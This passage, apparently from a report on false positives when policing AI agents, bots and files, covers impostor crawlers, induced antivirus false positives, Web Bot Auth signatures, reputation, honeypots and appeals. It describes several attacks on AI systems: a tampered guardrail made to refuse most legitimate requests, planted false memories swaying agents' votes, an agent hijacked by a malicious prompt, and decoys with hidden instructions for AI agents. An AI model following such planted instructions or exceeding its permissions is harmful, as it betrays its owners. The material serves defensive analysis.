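| 70 | 50 | 46,000 (2.3%) | 230,000 (2.3%) |
| 45 | 50 | 1.4 million (69%) | 230,000 (2.3%) |
| 45 | 37.5 | 450,000 (23%) | 2.3 million (23%) |
| 45 | 25 | 46,000 (2.3%) | 7.0 million (69%) |

The genuine agents behave exactly as before, but to catch as many impostors as it used to, the site must now block most of the genuine requests. If the impostors' scores fully matched the genuine ones, any threshold would block the same share of both groups, which is no better than blocking at random.

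A global consumer brand faced something like the case in the second row. Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts there in 31 days by watching what visitors did, and Pogorelec reports that about 82% of them had scored too low to set off conventional bot detection. A site relying on the score alone would have caught at most 18%. Lowering the threshold would have caught more, but it would also have flagged customers who scored in the same range.

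Financial firms worry about letting in impostors and about blocking real AI assistants. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises a survey of 300 leaders in US financial services, 79% of whom had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers. For 40%, the greatest fear was losing customers by blocking real assistants. Although 95% were confident that they could tell real assistants from impostors, only 45% reported catching and stopping impostors in real time. The survey came from Fingerprint, which sells technology for identifying visitors.

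An impostor's aims limit how closely it can imitate a legitimate program. A scanner built to steal passwords has to request them at some point. GreyNoise found that Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt, the file that states a site's rules for crawlers, more often than any other file, and never requested a file of credentials. Scanners using the six forged names never requested robots.txt. They could easily start doing so, but they could not stop requesting credentials without giving up the theft. Scrapers, which copy a site's content without permission, can imitate legitimate crawlers more closely because both read pages. HUMAN found that fake crawlers had read one luxury property listing on a single site more than 54,000 times. The total was suspicious, but any one of those requests could have passed for one from a real assistant answering a question about the property.

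### The Kaspersky experiment and the allegations of 2015

Impersonation can also hurt whoever is being impersonated. The scanners used ClaudeBot's exact name, so a site that blocked the name would have blocked Anthropic's real crawler too. Those scanners were looking for credentials, but someone could also misbehave under the name of a competitor's agent to get it banned.

Antivirus companies encountered induced false positives years ago. Around 2010, Kaspersky Lab suspected rivals of copying its verdicts instead of analysing files themselves. To test this, it reported ten harmless files as malicious to VirusTotal, which shares such verdicts among security companies. According to a 2015 Reuters report carried by iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous within a week and a half. A Kaspersky analyst presented the results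 openly in Moscow in January 2010. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributes the files to a German computer magazine but gives the same result.

Kaspersky's detection was deliberately false, and the other fourteen followed it, so all fifteen together were no better evidence than the first. They would still have looked overwhelming to anyone who checked one of these files.

Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all products did. Dr.Web never called the files malicious, so the first seven must have flagged them for some reason other than copying Dr.Web. The later ones may have copied the mistake.

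In the same Reuters report, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had secretly caused false positives in antivirus products from Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They said that researchers spent weeks or months working out how to make a rival's product misjudge good files, and that the co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks. The company said it "has never conducted any secret campaign to trick competitors". It said it was itself a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party caused it to flag files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the games platform Steam.

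In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who led the company's malware research, took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had altered a copy of the legitimate file to look malicious, and the program that detected the copy also flagged the original. His team went on to find thousands of legitimate files that had been copied and altered in the same way. AVG's former technology chief said such samples came in waves about four times a year, with the last wave in early 2013.

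The evidence about who did it is much weaker, and the account of two anonymous former employees is not enough to settle it. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer files, and Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. The dates fit the former employees' story, but they would also fit any other culprit who gave up once the companies improved their filters.

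Companies had a practical reason to copy each other's verdicts. Readers who commented on the KrebsOnSecurity article pointed out that more than 100,000 new samples arrived every day, too many for any one company to analyse, so the companies had to divide the work and trust each other. This is sensible as long as the errors are accidental. If a rival is right about 999 files in 1,000, copying its verdicts adds few false positives, and most of them will concern obscure files. But an adversary who can plant a false verdict will choose a printer driver or a part of Windows, so the rival's average accuracy gives no idea of how much damage the copied error will do.

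### Allergy attacks and false complaints

Some policing systems write their own detection rules. They collect traffic that looks like an attack, find a pattern the samples share, and block everything that contains it. This is much faster than waiting for an analyst, which matters when a new worm is spreading. But it gives attackers some influence over the rules, because they decide what their attacks contain. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker could manipulate such a system into blocking legitimate traffic on the network it was protecting. The paper called this an allergy attack because an allergy is an immune reaction to something harmless.

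In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that testing each new rule against a collection of normal traffic, as antivirus vendors test theirs against clean files, does not solve the problem, because normal traffic commonly has features that let an attacker get around the test. They devised two attacks that such a collection could not stop. They also proposed measuring the damage with a method based on PageRank, Google's way of ranking web pages by the links that lead to them. This is a sensible measure because blocking a page that many others link to does more harm than blocking an obscure one.

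On social networks, adversaries can try to get a legitimate user's account or posts removed by filing false complaints. Meta defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of its reporting tools to have accounts or content wrongly removed, usually to silence someone. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that reported activists and other critics of the government for violations they had not committed. Its members filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets. Many also ran fake accounts that posed as the targets, then reported the real accounts as fake. Gleicher does not say how many of the complaints succeeded.

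Large numbers of complaints are persuasive because each independent complaint multiplies the odds of guilt. Suppose that one account in about 10,000 breaks the rules, and that each complaint is three times as likely against a guilty account as against an innocent one. Ten independent complaints then multiply the odds of guilt by 3^10, or 59,049, and raise the probability from 0.01% to about 86%. If one group arranged all ten, they deserve no more weight than a single complaint, and the probability is only 0.03%. To know which figure is right, a platform has to know whether the complaints are independent.

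### AI police as a weapon

AI guardrails have the same weakness. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that an attacker who had tampered with a user's software could make Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, refuse more than 97% of that user's legitimate requests. Such an attacker could also crash the software, but users may mistake repeated refusals for ordinary overcaution and not look for an intruder. Schneier on Security reported in June 2026 that at least one malware author was exploiting AI scanners' tendency to refuse, so that a guardrail's false positive could cause a scanner to miss malware.

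An adversary can harm a legitimate system by inducing a false positive that causes a policing system to block it. A company could get a rival's shopping agent blocked during the hour when popular concert tickets go on sale, and the ticket site's records would show only a routine detection. An intruder could do the same to the AI agent investigating the intrusion. Guardrails delayed Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026 by accident, and an intruder who could cause such a delay deliberately would have more time to use stolen credentials.

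A few compromised agents may be enough to mislead a group of agents that judge one another. In an example from *PropGuard* (2026), eight AI agents discussed whether light fixtures count as a fixed asset in accounting, which they do. Three of the agents had false claims planted in their memories. After the discussion, the group voted five to three for the wrong answer, so the three had persuaded two honest agents. A group deciding whether a ninth agent was malicious could expel an innocent one in the same way. This single example was chosen to illustrate the attack and doesn't show how often it would work.

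Adversaries also make thresholds based on average costs unreliable. In the earlier example, wrongly deleting an agent cost $50,000 on average and missing a harmful one cost $1 million, which gave a threshold of 4.8%. An adversary would pick agents whose deletion does far more damage than average. If wrongly deleting one of those costs $1 million, the right threshold for it is 50%. The false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't predict the rate under attack either, because the adversary looks for a case that the system reliably gets wrong.

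### Defences and their limits

A policing system is harder to fool if it uses evidence that the adversary does not control. For example, a visitor to a website can give any name, but it cannot add its address to Anthropic's published list of addresses. GreyNoise advises letting a crawler in only if its address is on the list for the name it gives and its software's technical fingerprint also matches that name. Many sites do not check. PPC Land (2026) cites a DataDome test in which 79.7% of 698,214 websites neither blocked nor challenged a fake AI assistant. Some of those sites may let anyone read their public pages, in which case the false name gained the visitor nothing.

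The owner of the new site in the Search Engine Journal article used a third verdict, "unverifiable", when a check was inconclusive. He gave this verdict to 16 of the 20 requests sent under the name of CCBot, the crawler of the web archive Common Crawl. He then compared the addresses with Common Crawl's list, looked up the names registered for them, checked who owned them, and searched the archive for his site. All four checks pointed to impostors. This took a lot of manual work for 20 requests, and a large site would have to automate the checks or run them only on its most important visitors.

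Address lists also go out of date. Apple added 4,656 addresses to its crawler's list in a single update in August 2026. Sites that still used the old list were missing two-thirds of the addresses, and those that blocked unlisted visitors would have turned away the real crawler. Some agents now avoid this problem by signing their requests cryptographically, but according to PPC Land, few AI companies have adopted this method.

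For files, independent evidence means that each company analyses a file before labelling it malicious. Sharov said that a company that did so would never have fallen for tests like his. Security companies became less willing to accept a rival's verdict, and in 2015 executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem. For AI agents, *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector that examines a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it works. Its tests used harmful inputs that copied the format and style of harmless ones, so the wording did little to distinguish them. An operator can use such a detector only on models whose internals it can read, which usually excludes agents that run on another company's model.

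Fining agents when a reviewer rejects their accusations discourages false reports, but the right fine is hard to set. Suppose the fine is $10. An honest agent that is right nine times in ten loses $1 per report on average, which its owner may accept. A competitor who expects to gain $5,000 from an hour's outage will also pay $10. A $5,000 fine might deter the competitor, but it would cost the honest agent an average of $500 per report, and its owner would probably stop it from reporting anything.

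Penalties also require the operator to know who is behind a report. Meta removes networks that abuse its reporting tools, but the Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for fake ones would have missed much of it. Detecting coordination can produce false positives too. If an account really threatens people, many of them may report it within the same hour, and their reports will look much like an organised campaign.

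A delay before any irreversible action gives people time to notice a mistake, whether or not an adversary caused it. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) describes a bug that led the chat service Discord to ban people between May and July 2026 over harmless images, such as spreadsheets and chessboards, without human review. A reviewer would have seen that a picture of a chessboard was harmless. The telephone company whose visitors posed as desktop browsers was more careful. Its system scored more than 270,000 of their transactions as automated but not malicious, and the company let the traffic continue while monitoring it.

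Waiting also helps real attackers. Batchelder needed six hours to explain the printer files. The fake agent at the online marketplace made about 2,500 visits an hour, so a wait that long would have allowed about 15,000 more login attempts. Cequence recommends adding friction only where an impostor could do serious harm, such as at payments and changes to who controls an account. A genuine agent can pass an extra identity check there, perhaps with its owner's help, and lose only a little time.

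An adversary can keep an agent out of service using only reversible pauses. If each accusation pauses the agent for an hour and the adversary can trigger a new one every hour, the agent never resumes work. The operator can prevent this by requiring new evidence before pausing an agent again on a charge that a reviewer has already rejected. This requirement should apply only to the rejected charge, because the agent may have been hijacked since the review.

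## Credentials, reputation and decoys as evidence of legitimacy

A program can copy another program's name, timing and behavior, so a policing system that relies on appearance will keep confusing the two. Credentials, reputation and decoys provide evidence that is harder to fake, and each reduces a different kind of false positive. A credential prevents mistaken identity, because the system can check who sent a request. Reputation keeps widely used software from being flagged for looking unusual. A decoy reduces errors about intent, because legitimate systems have little reason to touch it.

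### How an agent signs a web request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets an automated visitor prove to a website which service it comes from. It builds on HTTP message signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. Signing a request requires the service's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft, which is still under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the organization that develops many of the internet's technical standards.

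1. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
2. Before each request, the agent puts together a short text containing the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the directory, the times at which the signature begins and expires, a fingerprint of the key, and a tag that identifies the protocol.
3. The agent signs this text with the private key. It sends the signature along with the request, plus a list of what the signature covers and the address of the directory.
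4. The site fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the public key that matches the fingerprint.
5. The site checks the expiry time and the tag, rebuilds the text from the request it received, and tests the signature against the public key.

The last step fails if anyone has changed the signed text or if the sender lacks the private key, so a scanner can't pass as Google-Agent just by using its name.

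This doesn't depend on the sender's internet address, so an honest agent can prove its identity even if it shares an address with thousands of strangers, or if its operator has just moved it to addresses that no site has listed yet. This removes the cause of the errors that followed from Apple's new crawler addresses, and it reduces how often honest agents are blamed for what others at the same address do.

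Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish three results. A request is verified if its signature checks out, invalid if the signature fails, and unverified if the site could not check it, perhaps because the directory was offline. One operator's outage can affect all its agents at every site at once, and a site that treated unverified requests as forgeries would block them all. For the same reason, the draft advises sites to keep using a stored copy of a directory when they can't reach the original.

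### Who accepts signatures

Cloudflare began recognising a first group of signed agents in August 2025. *The age of agents* (Lee) lists ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and two services that run browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. In November, the web firewall of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began letting agents with verified signatures through by default (AWS, 2025). Its rules for AI traffic had previously blocked unverified bots. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026), Visa and Mastercard have built their schemes for shopping agents on the same protocol.

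Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that the company signs only some requests from Google-Agent, the name its hosted AI agents use. It says the major bot-detection services and web firewalls support the protocol, but advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well. A site that accepted only signed requests would currently reject some requests from Google's agents.

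### What a valid signature leaves open

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". A criminal can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If a site blocks that domain, the criminal can register another. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

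Even an honest operator may have dishonest customers. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* distinguishes direct bots, which only their operator can use, from intermediaries, which act for many people. It calls the resulting problem "transitive trust", since a site may trust the company that runs an agent but not everyone who gives it instructions. If one customer uses a shopping agent to test stolen passwords, those requests carry the same valid signature as everyone else's. Blocking the agent would also block its honest customers. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user so that a site can act against that person alone.

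Someone else can also copy and reuse an agent's signature. A minimal signature covers the name of the site but not the page or the content of the request, so anyone with a copy could use it on that site until it expires, for example to submit a form when the agent had only read a page. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and an agent can narrow the signature to one page and one type of request. These limits protect the agent as well as the site, because the site would blame the agent for whatever someone else did with its signature.

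A stolen private key is worse, since the thief can sign new requests. The protocol has no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for each site to refresh its copy. The draft's example directory allows sites to keep a copy for a day, so a thief could keep impersonating the agent for up to a day after the operator discovered the theft.

### Identifiers for individual agents

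A Web Bot Auth signature typically identifies the service behind an agent, not the individual agent. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) propose that operators of critical infrastructure, starting with healthcare and finance, require every outside agent that uses their systems to provide its own identifier.

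Such an identifier would have three parts. The first is a lasting number or code for the individual agent, ideally one that others can verify cryptographically. The second is a description of the agent, which could include its developer, the model it runs on, what it may do, and who authorised it. The third is a registry where others can check that the identifier is genuine and still active.

In the report's invented example, a hospital uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The agent presents its signed token to an insurer, whose server checks it against the registry and lets the agent in. The agent then starts requesting the patient's past insurance records. The token permits it only to submit claims, so the insurer blocks the agent, warns other healthcare organisations about its identifier, and contacts the hospital. The hospital finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

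The token was valid throughout, so the insurer noticed the hijacking only because the agent exceeded its declared permissions. That test would have missed a hijacked agent that submitted false claims, because it would have stayed within its permissions. It would also have flagged a legitimate agent that needed an old record to complete a difficult claim, because the hospital had described the agent's job too narrowly. The AgentGuardian policy that allowed a research agent to read files only until 20:25 was too narrow in the same way.

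The identifier does make such a mistake easier to contain and correct. The insurer can stop one agent instead of everything from the hospital, and it knows whom to call. But the warning could spread the mistake, since other insurers might refuse the agent long after the first had apologised. The registry would therefore need a way to record when somebody clears an agent, as well as when somebody accuses it.

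Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that defenders cannot tell a hijacked agent from a legitimate one by its identifier alone, and they expect most agents that attackers run on their own models to have no identifier. Agents that work through an ordinary browser have no clean way to present one, and dozens of incompatible schemes are competing to become the standard. Current methods are better at confirming who issued an identifier than what the agent is or which tools it uses. For now, the proposal would mainly help defenders recognise legitimate agents, which is still useful for reducing false positives.

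### Reputation and the newcomer's problem

A policing system that has identified who made a program or sent an agent still has to determine whether to trust them. For this it can use reputation scores, which are based largely on age (how long something has been in use) and prevalence (how widely it is used).

The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Let q be the probability that somebody notices and reports a problem each time a malicious file is installed. If reports are independent, n installations without a report multiply the odds that the file is malicious by

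(1 − q)^n.

The table assumes that 5% of unknown files are malicious, that q is 2%, and that nobody wrongly reports a harmless file.

| Installations without a report | Probability that the file is malicious |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 4.1% |
| 50 | 1.9% |
| 200 | 0.09% |

A new file has no history, so it gets the average score for all unknown files, however carefully its author wrote it. If the system blocks every file that scores above 1%, a new file needs 82 clean installations to get through. A large company reaches that number within minutes of a release, but a developer with 40 users may never reach it, particularly if each new version starts again from zero, as unsigned programs do under SmartScreen. The block also prevents some of the installations that would have improved the file's score.

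A signing certificate can let a publisher keep its reputation from one version to the next, but the price of a commercial certificate deterred MacKenzie. The rule is therefore hardest on people who give their software away.

Coding agents make new files much more common. Each time an agent compiles a program to test it, the agent creates a file that nobody has run before. This may explain why none of the low-reputation programs that Sophos blocked agents from running appeared malicious. However, those blocks may have involved as few as three machines, and Sophos does not report where the files came from.

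How accurate reputation scoring looks depends on whether errors are counted by program or by user. If ten harmless programs have a million users each and 990 others have 100 users each, a system that blocks all the small ones is wrong about 99% of the programs but affects only about 1% of the users. An antivirus company that counts affected users would be pleased with this result, but nearly every developer would be unhappy because their program was blocked.

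Both measures are legitimate, but the second group's losses are partly avoidable. When a file has a 5% chance of being malicious, it is often worth running it in a sandbox or delaying it for a few minutes, but usually not worth deleting it. Reputation is also weak evidence of legitimacy when an attacker is patient, because they can behave well until a program is popular or take over one that already is.

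### The power of whoever keeps the list

A web agent's reputation increasingly depends on whether it is on a company's list. Cloudflare gives the status "Verified" to bots that identify themselves reliably and behave well, which includes obeying a site's instructions to crawlers and crawling at a reasonable speed. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare sits in front of about a fifth of all websites, so its decision whether to list a bot has effects far beyond its own business.

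Until August 2026, operators who applied for a listing had to email support to find out what had happened to their application. Some told Cloudflare that the process felt like a black box. Annual new applications had grown about sevenfold since 2023. Cloudflare now checks most of the technical details automatically, shows applicants the status of their request, and explains rejections.

A bot can lose its listing even if its operator has no bad intent. Cloudflare can remove a service if an attacker breaks into the service's addresses or if the operator fails to fix known vulnerabilities. Removal is sensible while an attacker is in control, but it also harms the service's honest users, and a small operator may take longer to recover than a large one.

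Large platforms can make registration easier for their own customers. Amazon offers AI agents a browser that signs their requests, and AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* explains that Amazon automatically registers the keys with Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Akamai, which all protect websites. Independent developers have to set up signing and register their keys themselves.

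Open-source agents that run on people's own computers have a more basic problem: where to keep the private key. If every copy of the program contains the same key, anyone can extract it and sign as that agent. If each user has a separate key, each starts without a reputation, and the key can be used to track them. The developers could run a central service that signs requests for everyone, but users would then depend on that service and reveal to it at least some of what their agents did. Goose's inclusion in Cloudflare's first group shows that an open-source project can get recognition, but this does not solve the problem for someone who runs a privately modified version.

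Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* praises the signatures but objects that the design makes Cloudflare "the arbiter and on-ramp". The criticism applies better to the list than to the protocol. Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that a site and an agent need no prior relationship, and any site can check a signature and form its own opinion of the sender. Most site owners lack the time and the traffic to judge thousands of unfamiliar agents, so they will probably keep using somebody's list. Several competing lists would at least give an operator rejected by one a chance of being accepted by another.

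A listing does not guarantee access either. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reports that verified bots used to get through automatically, but access now depends on a bot's category. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default for newly joined websites has been to block AI agents and training crawlers on pages with advertising. An agent blocked by this default has been correctly identified and is excluded because of its category.

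### Decoys that nobody should need

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server, database or password, that no legitimate user needs. The idea goes back at least to 1986, when Clifford Stoll, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used bait to track a West German hacker. Some honeypots run a real operating system so defenders can watch what an intruder does. Others are as simple as a false password in a file, which raises an alarm when somebody tries to use it.

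Decoys work well because very few legitimate sessions touch them and cause false alarms. In the earlier example of a million agent sessions, 100 of them harmful, the detector had a precision of about 1%. If a decoy attracts 30 of the harmful sessions and only one in 100,000 legitimate sessions, it raises 30 correct alarms and about ten false ones, for a precision of 75%. It also misses the other 70 harmful sessions, so it can support other detectors but not replace them.

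Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose honeypots designed for AI attackers. Their design has to do four things:

- Attract the agents, by imitating what they look for. An AI operating outside human control would need computing power and money, so the decoys could include fake cloud credentials or cryptocurrency wallets.
- Deceive them for long enough to learn something. The decoy should resemble a real system in its traffic and its replies, and an AI model can generate those replies.
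- Gather evidence of what the visitor is and what it wants, for example from its commands and the time it takes to respond.
- Integrate the results with the organisation's other defences, so that an alarm reaches its security staff or triggers an automatic block.

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, ran a decoy server containing hidden instructions that an AI agent might follow but a person or simple bot would ignore. It also measured reply times, because AI agents answer faster than people. By early 2026, the server had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible AI agents. Both tests confirmed three of them.

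These tests show whether a visitor is an AI, not whether it is hostile, because a harmless agent would also answer quickly and might follow the hidden instructions. The evidence of hostility is the visitor's presence on a server it supposedly had no reason to enter, so that evidence is weaker if harmless agents might have a reason to enter.

### False alarms from decoys

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect "near-zero false positives" from decoys. This is plausible for a decoy deep inside a company's network, but less so for one on the open internet, where programs contact every address they can find. Some of these programs belong to search engines or to researchers counting insecure devices. They also suggest getting a decoy indexed by search engines so that attackers can find it, which requires a legitimate crawler to visit it first. A connection to a public decoy is therefore weak evidence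 of an attack, much weaker than an attempt to log in with a stolen password.

Inside a company, backup programs and virus scanners read every file, including decoys. An administrator can put these programs on an allowlist because they are few and predictable. AI agents that explore files are harder to exempt. A coding agent looking for the cause of an error may search a whole disk and open a decoy called "passwords" along the way. If one legitimate session in 1,000 did this, the decoy in the example would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and its precision would fall from 75% to 3%.

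The institute's report treats any agent that touches a decoy outside its permitted area as having exceeded its limits. That is correct, and the owner may well want to know, but the agent has not necessarily been hijacked. A better response would depend on what the agent does next. The system could notify the owner if the agent reads a false password, and pause the agent if it tries to log in with that password, because logging in is a further deliberate step that few tasks require.

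Adversaries can also use decoys to cause false positives. The report describes attackers who fed the domains of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, after which other defenders blocked those domains. An attacker could similarly hide a link to a decoy on a web page and wait for a rival's agent to follow it. Defenders should therefore treat a decoy's records as evidence about whoever made contact, and separately check any names or addresses the visitor supplied.

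Skilled attackers may recognise a decoy and leave, although this seems harder than one might expect. In a study cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, all 120 professional testers who explored a network with decoys interacted with them extensively, even when the researchers had warned them about the decoys. AI agents may become better than people at spotting decoys, since one update to a popular attack program could give all its users a new way to detect them.

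### Fewer mistakes, less anonymity

Credentials require honest users or their agents to identify themselves, whereas decoys require nothing from them. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces anonymity, and advise operators that want to remain unidentified not to use the protocol. They also recommend against tying a key to a particular person or using long-lived identifiers that work everywhere, because both make tracking easier.

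Mittelsteadt and colleagues want almost the opposite for critical infrastructure. Their identifiers would last, work across organisations, and in some cases name the person who authorised the agent. This would help investigators connect attacks on different victims. It would also let organisations that shared their records reconstruct much of what a person's agent had done. They recognise that this conflicts with European data-protection law, which requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could confirm an agent's authority to make payments without revealing who granted it. Few systems use these proofs for this purpose yet.

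The two works also differ on visitors without credentials. Mittelsteadt and colleagues count a missing identifier as a useful signal, while Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing from a missing signature. Which is right depends on what share of honest agents sign. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a site, 100 of them are malicious, and none of the malicious ones sign. If 10% of the honest agents sign, 11% of the unsigned agents are malicious, hardly more than the 10% among all agents. If 90% of the honest agents sign, 53% of the unsigned agents are malicious.

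Meunier and Major are therefore roughly right for now, but their claim will become less true as more agents adopt their protocol. The 90 honest agents that still don't sign will look much more suspicious, though they haven't changed. Some will belong to hobbyists who never heard of the protocol, and others to people with good reasons for privacy, such as someone using an agent to read about an illness or domestic abuse. A site that started blocking unsigned agents then would make fewer errors about agents that sign but more about honest agents that don't.

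The exchange seems worthwhile for hospital and banking systems, where people already have to identify themselves and an impostor could do serious damage. It is much harder to justify for reading public pages, because a site can protect itself from overload by limiting how fast unsigned visitors make requests, without knowing who they are.

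## Appeals against automated decisions

Even with credentials and reputation to go on, policing systems will stop some honest agents and harmless programs. Their owners then need a way to get the decision changed. A working appeal has seven parts:

1. Notice. The owner learns that the system has acted, in time to respond.
2. Reasons. The owner learns which rule the system applied, and to what.
3. Standing. Somebody has the right to object.
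4. A separate reviewer. The original classifier would usually give the same file the same score, so someone or something else has to look at the case.
5. Deadlines, for the reviewer as well as for the person appealing.
6. Restoration of whatever the decision took away.
7. Correction of the detector, so that it does not make the same mistake in the next case.

Microsoft Defender blocked MacKenzie's scientific software. He received prompt notice and eventually got his software back, but he had to guess why it was blocked and could not tell whether Microsoft had changed anything to prevent the same problem for other developers.

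### YouTube's Content ID

Content ID is YouTube's system for finding copyrighted music and film in uploaded videos. It checks videos, not programs, but Google publishes unusually full figures on how people challenge it. Rightsholders such as record labels and film studios supply reference files, and the system compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on behalf of the rightsholder, who has chosen in advance whether to block matching videos, collect their advertising revenue or only track their views. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, rightsholders chose to collect the revenue for more than 90% of that year's claims.

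Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* describes how an uploader can respond:

1. During the upload, YouTube warns of material that may lead to a claim. The uploader can cut it out or dispute the claim before publishing.
2. If the uploader disputes a claim, the rightsholder has 30 days to release it, reinstate it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the rightsholder does not answer, the claim lapses.
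3. If the rightsholder reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The rightsholder then has seven days to release the claim or file a legal request for removal. Some uploaders whose videos have been blocked can go straight to this stage.
4. If YouTube removes the video, the uploader can file a counter-notification, a legal request to put it back. The rightsholder has ten business days to show that it has gone to court, and otherwise YouTube restores the video.

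The rightsholder who made the claim is the first to review a dispute. Google says it cannot establish who owns a work or has a licence because "we are not a court of law". That is fair, but it leaves the rightsholder to judge a complaint about its own claim, often with advertising revenue at stake. The 30-day limit partly makes up for this, since a rightsholder who ignores the dispute loses the claim.

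| | July to December 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1.02 billion | 2.50 billion |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 4.2 million (0.41%) | 12.8 million (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 66% | 67% |
| Appeals that uploaders won | 54% | 75% |
| Claims that reached a counter-notification | 2,996 | 10,698 |

In the second half of 2023, 94% of the YouTube uploaders who lost a dispute did not appeal, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. Many may have accepted that the rightsholder was right. But appealing also carries more risk. A claim usually affects only the video, whereas a successful removal request brings a copyright strike, and an uploader with three strikes can lose the whole channel. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes an EFF paper on creators who depend so heavily on YouTube that "they will avoid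 any action which would put their account in jeopardy".

Counter-notifications are also easy to get wrong. Of those disputing removals in the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded 21% to the rightsholder and rejected 76%. Some of the rejected ones lacked a legally required detail, such as the sender's address. Others argued that the uploader had credited the copyright owner, which is not the same as having permission.

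YouTube's Content ID is better at correcting its own data. In one case, a news channel supplied a reference file that contained NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. The file produced claims against other news channels that had used the footage, and against NASA's own channel. Winning a dispute releases the claim on one video, but when YouTube removes a bad reference file, it releases every claim that came from it, including claims against people who never objected.

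### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

Suppose a policing system makes 1,000,000 decisions against people, who dispute 1% of them, and reviewers find that 65% of the disputed decisions were wrong. The operator then knows of 6,500 errors. The error rate across all decisions should be lower than 65%, because people with a good case are more likely to object. It would be 0.65% only if all 990,000 undisputed decisions were correct. If a tenth of those were wrong, it would be more than 10%.

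To estimate how many undisputed decisions were wrong, the operator could draw 1,000 of them at random and have reviewers examine each as carefully as they would an appeal. If 50 were wrong, the best estimate would be 49,500 errors among all the undisputed decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36,000 to 63,000. Appeals would then have uncovered only about one error in nine. To estimate misses as well, the operator would need a second sample from the cases it had let through.

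In 2025, uploaders successfully disputed about 8.7 million Content ID claims, or 0.35% of the total. Some of these claims may have been valid, because a dispute also succeeds when the rightsholder misses the deadline to respond. The other 99.65% probably include many wrong claims on videos that earned too little to be worth disputing. When YouTube released figures for the first half of 2021, EFF objected to treating the low dispute rate as evidence that the system worked. It pointed out that unhappy creators could not easily leave, since YouTube was "the only game in town".

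Dispute rates can also be a misleading way to compare detectors. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims made by people and 0.54% of the automated ones. People may have made mistakes about twice as often as the software, but they may also have handled harder cases, such as short clips in a review, where an uploader is more likely to dispute the claim.

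Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading several thousand videos, which they kept private, and comparing the system's claims with what it should have done. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They found the matching technology advanced and blamed the errors mainly on YouTube's rules about who may use the system. Copyright trolls, who make dubious claims to collect money, accounted for much of the wrongful flagging.

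This 45% is the false positive rate for a chosen set of test videos, not the share of all claims that are wrong, which depends on what people normally upload. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 videos contain music that somebody can rightly claim, and 100 do not. At the measured rates, Content ID would make 495 correct claims and 45 wrong ones, so 8% of its claims would be wrong. If the videos were split evenly, 45% of its claims would be wrong. Even 8% is more than 20 times the share of claims that uploaders overturned through disputes in 2025, although ordinary uploads may be easier to judge than the test videos.

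### Michigan's MiDAS

Operators sometimes review old decisions whether or not anyone appealed. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud in unemployment benefits. For nearly two years, the agency could use MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, find them guilty and start collecting the money without staff reviewing the case.

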